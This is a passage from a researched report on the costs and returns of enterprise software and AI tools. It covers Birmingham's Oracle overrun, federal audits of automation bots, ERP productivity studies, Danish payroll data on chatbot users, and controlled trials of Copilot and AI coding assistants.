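| After the first launch slipped | £40 million |
| Auditors' estimate, February 2025 | About £109 million |
| Forecast to 2027/28, January 2026 | £144 million |
| Spent by November 2026 | £128 million |

Grant Thornton published a 66-page report on February 20, 2025. Computer Weekly's *Auditor* describes its central findings as failures of governance and a poor grasp of risk. The auditors also described a culture in which "bad news was not welcome" or officers felt uncomfortable giving it, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Auditors highlight poor oversight and reporting at city council*. Officials who knew about the problems may not have passed them on, which could help explain why the estimates stayed low for so long. That explanation doesn't fit neatly under either delusion or deception.

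The rebuild was still at risk in January 2026, when councillors questioned Grant Thornton about poorly prepared data and a 5% chance that the council would abandon the project, according to Computer Weekly's *Birmingham Oracle project Data cleansing and resourcing issues*. The new version went live in August 2026, and in November the programme director told the audit committee that it had no "showstopper" faults. By then the council had spent £128.1 million, 6.4 times the original budget. About one IT project in 43 exceeds its budget by at least that much, according to the power-law formula.

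Even if the full £27 million of savings now arrives, the return is (27 − 128.1) / 128.1, or minus 79%. The comparison is imperfect because the 2019 budget covered schools and the rebuild doesn't, and because keeping the old SAP system would have cost money. Neither adjustment is likely to turn the loss into a gain.

Audit Reform Lab, a research group at the University of Sheffield, reached a much higher figure by adding lost savings and weaker tax collection to the project's cost. It estimated the damage at £216.5 million by April 2026. This total depends on assumptions about what would have happened without the failure. The council wrote off £69 million of planned savings in 2023/24 alone, more than twice the £27 million in the business case, so some of the lost savings must come from other plans.

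The council's 2023 section 114 notice, a formal warning that it couldn't balance its budget, had several causes. Audit Reform Lab argues that an equal pay bill, announced too early and possibly overstated, drew attention away from the Oracle software and years of tight budgets. Grant Thornton (2024), the council's auditor, replied that the group's report was inaccurate and misleading about the firm's role. The council has since made £300 million of cuts, but nobody has established how much of that the software caused.

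No supplier was publicly known to have repaid any money by November 2026. The council had signed completion certificates in October 2022, and Evosys presented them when the council later challenged its work. Oracle won a contract of almost £10 million to help rescue the project.

### A bank that kept lowering its forecast

Birmingham discovered its losses after go-live, but a global bank described in McKinsey's *How to avoid the three common execution pitfalls that derail automation programs* saw its expected returns shrink during development. Its leaders had approved a business case worth millions of dollars for automation, starting with RPA, and expected to capture 80% of the potential value in the first year. Once developers began work, the estimate fell to 50%, then 30%, and finally to less than 10%. The programme lost support. The bank then spent more than a year developing a platform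 that combined RPA with AI, and much the same thing happened.

McKinsey gives no sums, so the figures here are invented to illustrate the change. If the potential value was $10 million a year and the bots cost $4 million, the original forecast of $8 million a year would repay the cost in six months. At 10% of the potential value, or $1 million a year, it would take four years, and the bank would have to keep the bots working throughout as its other systems changed.

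McKinsey attributes such failures to complexity that planners overlook, such as poor input data, variations for different clients and steps that staff never wrote down. In a second case from the article, a professional-services firm hoped to save 60% of the cost of a team of 20 who entered transactions by hand. The team turned out to serve hundreds of customers, each with its own requirements, and to use more than five input systems. The bot needed hundreds of variations and still required manual work at several points. The firm abandoned it and had its IT department connect the systems in the traditional way.

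The bank's falling forecast is arguably a sign of good management. The bank revised its estimates and lost interest before putting the bots into wide use, whereas HUD's technology office never revised its early estimates and kept reporting about 13 times the hours its bots were saving. A company that measures a project honestly may therefore look worse, at least for a while, than one that doesn't.

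McKinsey doesn't name the bank or the year, so outsiders can't check the account, and the firm sells advice on avoiding these mistakes. It estimated that about half of automation programmes in general were delivering some value, but only a handful on the scale promised. This estimate was based on experience with clients, much like EY's 30 to 50% figure.

### A voice bot and 45 jobs

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot on its phone lines, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. It said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologized, said that its assessment had not considered everything relevant, and told the 45 employees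 they could keep their jobs.

The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week was a weak basis for the cuts. Forty-five people working 37.5 hours a week provide about 1,690 hours, so 2,000 calls would fill their time only if each took about 50 minutes. If each call took ten minutes, the bot had replaced the work of about nine people. The bank may have expected the bot to take many more calls later, but then it would have been cutting jobs based on a forecast.

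The union had an interest in its account, so the bank's admission, which went against its own interest, is better evidence. Neither side gave figures for the bot's cost or savings, so the return is unknown. The bot may have been useful, because the bank reversed the staff cuts but didn't say that the technology had failed.

### Auditing the hours that bots save

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US federal agencies, have audited several RPA programmes and most consistently found that the agencies didn't know what their bots cost. In 2020 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* recommended that the tax agency assign direct and indirect costs to each project, so that it would know the true cost of each bot. It also identified $2,427,000 that the agency could put to better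 use. HUD's and GSA's records also didn't show what their bots cost.

The HUD Office of Inspector General checked claimed time savings most thoroughly. One bot was meant to save 2,100 hours a year by emailing a survey form to grant recipients, but the saving fell to 24 hours after HUD reduced the bot's scope. HUD's technology office had also credited three billing bots with saving 500 hours each, when the finance office had meant 500 hours in total. HUD spent at least $104,811 on another bot to send notices to grant recipients before staff concluded that it had no real advantage over mail merge in Microsoft Office.

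Some savings were lost because of how the bots ran. One office found a bot impractical because the employee in charge of it couldn't do anything else on the assigned machine while the bot was working. HUD's system could have recorded how often each bot ran and failed, but the central logs weren't being saved and nobody had noticed. The inspector general estimated that if three finished but unused bots went into service and performed as expected, the total saving would rise to 2,091 hours, still only 15% of what HUD had claimed.

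Other agencies reported saving far more hours. In the same evaluation, HUD's inspector general cited figures from a GSA-led federal network of RPA users. The network credited GSA with more than 100 bots and 430,000 hours saved a year, or roughly 4,300 per bot, and the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service with nearly 100 bots and more than 65,000 hours, or about 650 per bot. HUD's seven working bots averaged 145 hours. HUD's inspector general wrote in a footnote that it had not checked the other agencies' figures. Nine months later, GSA's own inspector general found no adequate evidence for GSA's claimed savings.

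Differences in the work could explain some of this gap, since a bot that handles thousands of invoices saves more than one that sends occasional reminders. But the higher figures are the unverified ones. The GSA Office of Inspector General approved the agency's corrective steps in June 2026 after limited testing but didn't publish a new total for hours saved, so GSA's original claim of 240,000 hours has not been confirmed or replaced.

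### Which failures become public

Most of the detailed evidence here comes from public bodies because the law requires them to disclose it. Birmingham City Council's *Notice of Public Interest Report* (2025) cites the Local Audit and Accountability Act 2014, under which anyone could inspect and copy the auditors' report and the council had to consider it at a meeting. However, Grant Thornton put its findings about the suppliers in a separate report that the council can keep confidential for legal reasons. By contrast, the bank in McKinsey's article that gave up on two automation efforts remains anonymous.

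In the 2022 data, public projects cost 210% of their estimates on average and private ones 140%, with medians of 100% and 90%. This doesn't mean that public projects go wrong more often, because US agencies had to release their records, while private firms could refuse, and most did. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference between the public and private data in the shape of the tail of the cost distribution.

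The private-company failures that people hear about are usually large enough to affect the accounts or coincide with a bankruptcy, and writers can easily overstate software's role in them. Flyvbjerg and Budzier link the American retailer Kmart's 2002 bankruptcy to two IT projects, of $1.4 billion and $600 million, but also note that it was already losing ground to Walmart and Target. A company that quietly drops a $400,000 system would rarely attract a case study, and neither would one whose system works as planned, unless the vendor wants a success story.

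Unusually difficult successes get some attention. Emirates Bank was replacing its core banking system when it merged with the National Bank of Dubai, and the merger doubled the size of the project. Flyvbjerg and Budzier report that the project finished 7% late and 18% over its original estimate, so a table of project outcomes would count this success as both late and over budget.

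## Evidence from company accounts and payroll records

Company accounts can help measure benefits that project records leave out. Researchers match a list of companies that bought a system to published accounts and check whether the buyers produced more from the same resources than other companies did. This method doesn't rely on managers' judgments of whether the project succeeded. Payroll records allow a similar comparison for workers who use generative AI.

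### Matching software sales to accounts

Hitt and colleagues worked from SAP America's record of every licence it sold between 1986 and 1998 for R/3, its ERP package. The record gave the date of each purchase, the go-live date and the parts of the system in use. They matched 70% of the customers to Compustat, a database of the accounts of publicly traded companies. This gave them 4,069 yearly records from about 350 SAP customers and nearly 20,000 from other companies. They then fitted an equation of a standard kind:

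ln(output) = *a* + *b*₁ ln(capital) + *b*₂ ln(labour) + *b*₃ ln(materials) + *c* × adopter

The full equation also has terms for industry and year. "Adopter" is 1 for an SAP customer and 0 for any other company. The first four terms predict how much a company should produce from its equipment, staff and materials, and *c* is the average gap in output between SAP customers and other companies after accounting for those inputs. If *c* is 0.023, an SAP customer produces about $102.3 million where a similar company without SAP produces $100 million.

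The main problem with this method is reverse causation. Suppose well-run companies are already 4% more productive than their rivals, and only they have the spare cash and competent managers to take on a $15 million installation. Even if the software does nothing, the equation gives a gap of 4%. The opposite bias is also possible, because a company in trouble may buy an ERP system to fix its problems, which would make the software look harmful.

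### SAP's customers before and after installation

Hitt and colleagues measured productivity in two ways, by output and by value added, which is sales minus materials.

| | Value added | Output |
|---|---|---|
| SAP customers compared with other companies | +4.2% | +2.3% |
| Customers during installation, compared with before | +3.6% | +2.4% |
| Change once installation was complete | −4.7% | −1.7% |
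| Net change since before installation | −1.1% | +0.7% |

The first row has the statistically solid result, but it is also the most exposed to reverse causation. Hitt and colleagues counted a company as an adopter in every year if it adopted SAP at any point, and their 4,069 records average nearly 12 years per customer out of a possible 13. Much of the gap between adopters and non-adopters therefore dates from before the software was running. They acknowledge that better-performing companies tended to adopt ERP.

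The other rows compare SAP customers only with one another, so differences between customers and other companies do not affect the estimates. None of the changes is clearly different from zero. In a subset of large companies for which the researchers also had data on computers, value added fell by a statistically significant 6.9% after completion. The data end in 1998, when few installations had been finished for long. ERP benefits are slow to begin, so the data may stop just before any recovery at most companies.

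The market value of SAP customers, adjusted for their assets, rose by 6.3% during installation and another 1.6% on completion. Neither increase was statistically significant at the 5% level, but the total of 7.9% was. Hitt and colleagues suggest that investors were paying for things that don't appear on a balance sheet, such as redesigned processes and trained staff.

The results for SAP's separate software modules hint that much of the gain depends on management. Companies that installed only the core manufacturing and finance modules were no more productive than companies without SAP. Those that added the human resources module were 8.2% more productive by value added. Software for staff records is unlikely to be worth that much, and Hitt and colleagues think these companies may also have been investing in modern ways of managing people.

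The researchers' ties to SAP are a reason for some caution. One of the three had won an SAP award for university partners three times. But SAP supplied only the list of purchases, and the performance figures came from audited accounts. The study also reported a slowdown after installation, which SAP is unlikely to have wanted publicized.

### Separating the purchase from the use

A second study, *Which Came First, IT or Productivity?* (Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu, 2006), used the long delay between buying an ERP system and going live to investigate the direction of causation between IT and productivity. It examined 623 publicly traded US customers of one large, unnamed vendor from 1998 to 2005. Wu had also worked on the SAP study. Scientific-Atlanta, a broadband equipment maker that the researchers interviewed, decided to buy an ERP system in 1992, for example, but bought it in December 1994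 and was fully live in January 1997.

Companies that buy ERP because they are successful should already be doing well when they sign the contract, whereas any improvement caused by ERP should appear only after the system goes live. Aral and colleagues therefore estimated the two effects separately.

| | Linked to purchase | Linked to go-live |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per employee | +0.9% | +7.1% |
| Inventory turnover (cost of goods sold / stock held) | +4.0% | +15.2% |
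| Sales per dollar of assets | +4.9% | +16.6% |
| Pretax profit per dollar of assets | −0.4% | −4.4% |
| Pretax profit per dollar of sales | +0.5% | −7.0% |

The first three go-live figures are statistically significant, but the purchase figures and the two negative profit figures are not. Aral and colleagues concluded that using ERP causes performance gains, and they reached the same conclusion in a later draft that enlarged the sample to 698 companies (Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu, 2007).

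The 15.2% gain in inventory turnover would let the average company in the sample support the same sales with about $660 million of inventory instead of $761 million. That would free about $100 million once, which is worth about $10 million a year if the company's cost of capital is 10%. Yet the production equation, which controls for materials and equipment, gave a productivity effect of −0.2%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. One possible reason is that sales per employee rises when a company starts buying parts it used to make, even if it is no more efficient overall.

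The causal argument is cleverer than the usual comparison, but it has two weaknesses. First, the purchase estimates are imprecise. The true figure for sales per employee could plausibly be anywhere from −8% to +10%, a range that includes the 7.1% linked to go-live. Second, the equations control for each company's industry but not for its own usual level of performance, so they partly compare customers that had gone live with customers that hadn't. Aral and colleagues mention in a footnote that some companies buy ERP and never go live. If these tend to be the badly run ones, the companies that do go live will look better even if the software does nothing for them.

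The profit figures may also be too favorable. They draw on 3,160 yearly records, compared with 4,302 for sales per dollar of assets. The equations use the logarithm of profit, which is undefined for a loss, so loss-making years probably dropped out. If so, the estimate omits any year in which a company lost money because its ERP system failed.

### Profits, share prices and the dip

Hendricks, Singhal and Stratman (2007), whose work Aral and colleagues discuss, followed companies after 186 announcements of ERP projects in the 1990s. They found some evidence of higher profitability but no improvement in share prices. *ERP system implementation announcements*, a study of 112 US companies between 1990 and 2010, found that share prices rose by more than the market would explain when companies announced their projects. The two results are compatible because a rise on the day of the announcement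 reflects the returns investors expect, while Hendricks and colleagues studied what happened later.

Annual and quarterly accounts can hide a short disruption. McAfee (2002) tracked orders at a high-tech manufacturer that switched to an ERP system all at once. Deliveries became slower and less punctual right after the switch, then improved over several months until they were significantly better than before. The company had not reorganized much at the time, so the initial decline came mainly from staff learning the system.

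The dip isn't inevitable. Cotteleer and Bendoly (2006), in *Order Lead-Time Improvement Following Enterprise Information Technology Implementation*, studied a company they call Tristen Corporation, where the time taken to fill orders had been flat before the new system, improved immediately after go-live and kept improving. These two cases show that a dip and an immediate gain are both possible, but not which is more common.

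### Average gains beside high failure rates

These studies found average gains in the years when people were saying that 90% of ERP projects failed. Hitt and colleagues repeat the 90% figure in a footnote, but correctly describe it as the share of projects that end up late or over budget. Such projects can still pay off. Suppose a company with $1 billion in revenue budgets $20 million for an ERP system and spends $40 million. If productivity rises by 1%, the company gains $10 million a year and recovers its money in four years instead of two.

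An average gain can also come from a minority of buyers. Aral and colleagues compared customers that used only ERP with those that later added the vendor's software for managing suppliers or customers. The companies with ERP alone had sales per employee about 7% lower than customers that hadn't gone live, and their productivity was 4.9% lower. Companies with the extra software had sales per employee about 39% higher, but the software probably didn't cause all of that difference. Aral and colleagues favour the explanation that companies whose ERP projects succeed go on to buy more, while disappointed companies stop.

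They don't say how many companies were in each group, but their estimates allow a rough calculation. On the logarithmic scale they use, the effect on sales per employee is −0.077 for ERP alone, +0.327 with the extra software, and +0.069 for all ERP users together. If the last number is roughly a weighted average of the other two, the share of records from companies with extra software is:

(0.069 + 0.077) / (0.327 + 0.077) = 36%

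Perhaps 64% of the yearly records after go-live came from companies doing slightly worse than customers still waiting for their systems, even though the average was positive. That is much closer to the surveys in which about half of deployers got less than half of the expected benefits. The calculation doesn't mean that ERP hurt 64% of its users, because some of those companies may have been weaker from the start, and some bought the extra software later.

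### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) offer a reason why gains from a major technology might take years to appear in accounts. A company that buys such a technology also has to train people, clean up data and redesign its work. Accountants usually record this spending as an expense in the year the company pays for it, though the results will be useful for years. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and later rises, in a J-shaped curve.

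Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and sells $100 million a year. For two years, it takes 50 people off their normal work to reorganize the company around a new system. Sales fall to $95 million a year with the same payroll, so measured productivity falls 5%. In the third year, those 50 people return to their normal work and the new methods raise sales to $104 million.

| | Sales | Measured productivity, compared with the start | Unmeasured investment |
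|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100 million | – | – |
| Years 1 and 2 | $95 million a year | −5% | $5 million a year |
| Year 3 onward | $104 million a year | +4% | – |

The statistics understate output during the reorganization and overstate the improvement afterward. In the first two years, the company's true output was $100 million a year, including $5 million worth of better methods that its staff built and nobody counted. Measured productivity then jumps by 9.5% between the second and third years. The company gave up $10 million of sales to gain $4 million a year, so it breaks even two and a half years after the reorganization ends, and a researcher who stopped at the end of year two would record a failure. This calculation leaves out the price of the software.

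The ERP evidence fits this only in part. Market value rose during installation, as one would expect if investors could see the unmeasured investment. But the timing of the productivity changes does not fit, because Hitt and colleagues found a gain during installation and a loss afterwards. They think many parts of a system were working before companies declared the project complete. Aral and colleagues looked for delayed gains and found none. Their estimates of the further change in productivity one, two and three years after go-live were −1.1%, −3.2% and −2.1%, all too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

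McElheran and colleagues (2025) tested for the curve in American factories' use of AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) cites their study as having observed it. A factory that adopts AI may have to change its production line, so its curve could be deeper than that of an office buying chatbot licences.

The J-curve is a useful idea but easy to abuse. In a project's early years, a company's accounts look the same whether the gains are delayed or the project has failed, so a vendor can always tell a disappointed customer that the gains are coming. Testing the idea requires measuring the hidden investment or following adopters long enough to see whether productivity recovers.

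### Danish payroll records and chatbots

Denmark has some of the best data for following AI adopters. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots should affect early, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers. About 25,000 of the 115,000 people they invited in late 2024 gave complete answers. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly records from the tax authorities of each person's pay, hours and occupation, so the researchers could compare what people said about chatbots with what employers paid them.

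The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time among chatbot users with the change among non-users. At the end of 2024, workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who had neither used them nor been encouraged to. Those who used them without encouragement earned about 4% more. These gaps already existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and users' pay has since moved in line with everyone else's, so a simple comparison would wrongly credit chatbots with the premiums. This is a clear case of reverse causation, which the SAP comparison in the first row of the earlier table could not rule out.

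After adjusting for existing gaps and trends, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that chatbots had about zero effect on pay and hours. They ruled out average effects larger than 2%, both for workers and for whole workplaces. The result was the same for daily users, for people who said they saved more than an hour a day, and for each of the 11 occupations, though the estimates for single occupations are less precise. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and laid off staff at similar rates to those that didn't.

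Chatbots had changed some of the work. Among users, 85% said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. At workplaces with a chatbot policy, tool or training programme, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI. Around 35% of the new AI-related tasks were checking AI's output or keeping its use within the rules, and another 26% were fitting the tools into the workplace. Humlum and Vestergaard think some organizations may be at the bottom of a J-curve, where the work of adapting to a new technology holds back productivity before the gains arrive, and these new tasks are consistent with that.

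The records also show that chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation. Earnings for those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than for other employed Danes. That gap probably overstates the effect of chatbots, since people often change jobs for better pay and most of the comparison group did not change jobs.

An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reached much the same conclusion but ruled out effects larger than 1%. It estimated that workers saved 3% of their time on average and found that little of this gain reached their pay. The new limit of 2% is more cautious and is the better figure to quote.

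### Jobs exposed to AI in the United States

Many American studies use payroll or survey data on jobs that don't show which employers use AI. Researchers instead score each occupation by how much of its work AI could do, then compare high-scoring occupations with low-scoring ones. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings had risen in higher-scoring occupations, with little or no effect on unemployment.

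Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a payroll company, to study employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these occupations fell by about 6% between late 2022 and mid-2025, while employment of older workers rose. In August 2026, the same researchers reported that young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

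If companies were employing fewer junior staff because of AI, junior employment should have fallen most at the companies that use it. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline for young Danes in occupations exposed to AI, but it was no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Something other than AI seems to have caused the decline in Denmark, at least up to the end of 2024. Researchers haven't been able to make this comparison with the American data, and the Danish result for chatbots may not hold for later tools that can do whole tasks.

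### A profit study of American banks

Only one of these AI studies, Kikuchi's *The Innovation Tax* (2026), uses profits. It reports that adopting generative AI cut American banks' return on equity, their profit as a share of shareholders' money, by 4.28 percentage points. The loss was 5.17 points at smaller banks and 1.29 at larger ones. Kikuchi calls this an "implementation tax" and interprets it as the first part of a J-curve.

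The average return on equity in the data was 10.8%, so the claimed loss is about two-fifths of a typical bank's profit. A bank with $500 million of equity would lose $21 million a year. That is more than Forrester's model company of 25,000 employees spends on Copilot in three years, and it is hard to see how a small bank could have spent that much on AI in 2023.

The evidence behind the number is thin:

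- The study begins with 809 banks, but the causal estimate compares ten adopters with 36 others.
- A bank counts as an adopter if its filings with the US financial regulator contain one of a list of phrases, which includes "digital transformation" and "robo-advisor". A bank could mention ChatGPT without buying anything.
- The comparison starts in the first quarter of 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed and rising interest rates were hurting some banks much more than others.

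Kikuchi's quarter-by-quarter results point the other way. Adopters' return on equity fell relative to the comparison group before they first mentioned AI, reaching 3.1 points below it, and then improved by 1.9 points. Kikuchi attributes the early fall to spending on preparation, but it is at least as likely that struggling banks started talking about AI, or that the fall had nothing to do with AI. In a second model in the same paper, adopters have a slightly higher return on equity. The study deserves little weight as a measure of what AI costs a bank.

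### What a null result can rule out

The Danish study weakens business cases that promise large, quick wage savings from chatbots, such as a 10% cut in the wage bill within two years. The average workplace that encouraged chatbot use had come nowhere near that by December 2024. The same records should also have shown any substantial savings on overtime or hiring.

Payroll records are much weaker evidence about output than about pay. An employer that got 5% more work from the same staff at the same pay would have the same payroll records as one that got no extra work. The Danish data on companies' finances end in 2022, so Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't test for effects on sales or profits. The central banks' panels of executives can't rule out small gains either.

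The 2% limit also leaves room for returns that buyers would care about. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an employee earns $60,000 a year and the tool costs $960, or 1.6% of the salary. If the tool adds work worth 1.9% of the salary, or $1,140, the return is 19%. Even if the employer passed the whole gain on in higher pay, the study could not distinguish it from zero. With an average time saving of 3%, of which only part becomes output and only part of that reaches wages, one should expect a tool that works to raise pay by well under 1%.

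Difference-in-differences compares users with non-users, so it would also miss a change that affected both equally. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this by comparing the 11 occupations with the rest of the economy, and found that the occupations' share of all hours and earnings stayed at about 20%. This makes a large hidden effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

The Danish records also stop only two years after ChatGPT came out, and many of the workplaces had been encouraging chatbot use for less time than that. An ERP study that stopped 24 months after the purchase would have ended before the average system began to produce returns. The Danish records cover chatbots that answer questions, not the agents companies have been deploying since.

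## Controlled trials of generative AI at work

Payroll records show what employers paid for work but not how much work they got. To measure output, researchers can run a controlled trial that assigns the tool at random. This avoids the problem with the Danish pay gaps, because it spreads skilled workers, motivated workers and well-run teams fairly evenly across both groups. A later difference in output between the groups most likely comes from the tool.

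Employers often prefer a staged rollout, in which every team gets the tool but some get it earlier. Researchers compare the teams that have it with the teams still waiting. If the order is random, this is a controlled trial that ends when the last team gets access. If managers choose the order, researchers must assume that the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same pace.

Both designs estimate how much a tool changed something countable, such as chats resolved per hour, for particular people over particular months. They usually leave out the tool's cost and the value of the extra output, both of which a business case needs.

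### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) followed 5,172 customer-support chat agents working for a Fortune 500 company that sells business software. An AI tool based on GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, monitored each chat and suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. The rollout began in the fall of 2020, according to *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026), a summary of the study.

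Staff resolved 15% more issues per hour with the tool. They finished each chat faster, handled more chats at once and solved a slightly larger share of them. Less skilled and less experienced staff gained the most, resolving 30% more issues per hour. Staff with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience who did not. The most skilled and experienced staff became only a little faster, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

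Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool passed on the habits of the best staff to everyone else. When the software went down, its users still worked faster than before they had it, so they had apparently learned something. The weaker staff also began to write more like the stronger ones. If this explanation is right, a company with many new recruits should gain much more than one with a settled, skilled team. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top performers.

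The American company didn't choose at random who got the tool first, so the 15% is a little less certain than a trial result. Staff who work 15% faster can answer the same number of queries in 13% fewer hours, so a company that spends $10 million a year on support could save at most $1.3 million on staff hours, before it pays for the tool. It would have to employ fewer people or take on more work to get even that. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or total demand for staff, but they found that fewer new staff quit, which saves money on hiring and training that the $1.3 million doesn't include.

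### Software developers at three companies

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant distinct from Microsoft 365 Copilot, worked as an autocomplete in 2022 and 2023, suggesting the next lines of code as a developer typed. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three experiments that companies had run to decide whether to adopt it. They counted pull requests, which are batches of code that developers submit for review before adding them to a larger product.

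| Company | Experiment | Developers | Effect of using Copilot on weekly pull requests | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 to April 2023 | 1,746 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | July to December 2023 | 320 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| An electronics manufacturer | September to October 2023 | 3,054 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | | 4,867 in the analysis | +26% | +6% to +46% |

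The ranges, calculated from the published standard errors, are wide because developers' output varies a lot and many submit nothing in a given week. The combined figure gives more weight to more precise results. Microsoft's result gets 64% of the weight and is the only one that is statistically significant by itself. Accenture started a second trial but abandoned it after layoffs hit 42% of the participants. A rough estimate from that trial's data is a 39% fall in pull requests, with a very large margin of error, and including it lowers the combined gain to 21%.

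The 26% applies to developers who used Copilot, not to everyone who was offered it. Between 30% and 40% of developers never tried it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks, and it took two more emails in February 2023 to bring the share to 42.5%. Cui and colleagues therefore had to calculate the effect on users from the difference between the groups:

effect of use = effect of access / extra share of people who use the tool because they have access

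Suppose developers with access to an AI tool complete 9% more work than those without, and 60% of the first group use it while nobody in the other group does. If the tool has no effect on people who don't use it, the users must have gained 15% on average (9 / 0.6). A manager who buys licences for everyone should expect the 9% gain, at least until more people use the tool.

Developers can open more pull requests without finishing more work, by splitting the same job into smaller pieces or writing longer code that does no more. Cui and colleagues argue that each company's habits keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. The evidence on quality is mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of the requests. At Accenture, developers compiled their code far more often with Copilot, but the share of attempts that succeeded fell by 17%, which could mean that they were accepting suggestions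 and then checking whether they worked.

Two of the six researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. That is a reason for caution, but the study's design guards against bias better than anything in the vendor-funded return studies, and the researchers published the unfavourable Accenture trial.

### Email, meetings and documents

Microsoft also ran a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office tool in Forrester's model. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half received a licence, and the firms agreed to keep the two groups separate for six months. An earlier report on the trial, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), covers 56 firms and over 6,000 workers, so readers may see either set of figures.

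The results come from logs of people's activity in Microsoft's programs, not from their opinions. "Regular users" in the table are people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they received a licence.

| Hours a week | Before | Change for everyone given a licence | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
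| Blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Video meetings | 5.2 | No clear change | No clear change |

Regular Copilot users answered about as many email conversations as before in 31% less time. They may also have finished documents faster, especially those with several authors, but they didn't complete more of them. Copilot was most popular in video meetings, where it can write summaries, but the time spent in them didn't change.

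Dillon and colleagues think workers changed the habits they could change alone, such as how they read email. Shortening a meeting needs everyone's agreement, and most participants had only one close colleague with a licence. Firms could buy no more than 300 licences each at the time. Giving Copilot to a whole department might lead to bigger changes, though workers with more licensed colleagues didn't cut their meetings either.

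Workers with licences used Copilot in 6% of weeks on average at one firm and 75% at another. Their employer predicted their use better than their industry or previous working habits did, perhaps because some firms offered training or managed the rollout better.

The saving averages 5.6 hours a month across everyone with a licence and 15.4 hours among regular users. Forrester's perceived gain of nine hours a month lies between the two, so it is at least plausible for people who use the tool. But Dillon and colleagues did not measure productivity, and time saved on email can go to other tasks of little value. In the earlier example, a company with 1,000 staff that saved 30 minutes a day broke even if 17.5% of the freed time became useful. At the 1.3 hours a week saved across all licence holders, or about 15 minutes a day, the company would need 34% of it to become useful.

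### Experienced developers who got slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial by METR, a research organization that tests the abilities of AI models. METR recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with an AI chat and agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025.

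The list of jobs was fixed in advance, so developers could not look more productive by splitting up their work. This avoids the main doubt about using pull requests as a measure. Each developer also worked under both conditions, so differences in skill matter less.

The developers completed 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Jobs took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a saving of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%.

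The developers usually predicted correctly which jobs would take longest, with or without AI, and misjudged only the effect of the tool.

Screen recordings show that with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and reviewing and cleaning up its output took 9% of their time. Becker and colleagues think the size of the projects, the developers' deep knowledge of them, the AI's unreliability and its lack of information about unwritten rules all contributed to the slowdown. They think over-optimism did too, because developers who expect AI to help may keep using it where it doesn't.

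Inexperience with Cursor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but they were slowed down about as much as the others, and Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. A stronger objection is that the 16 developers knew their code extremely well, so they had little to learn from an assistant, like the most skilled customer support staff. Becker and colleagues warn that AI might make developers much faster on new projects or unfamiliar code.

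### The follow-up that developers would not finish

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more people, then announced in February 2026 that it could no longer trust the design. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains the decision and reports data on 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

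| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

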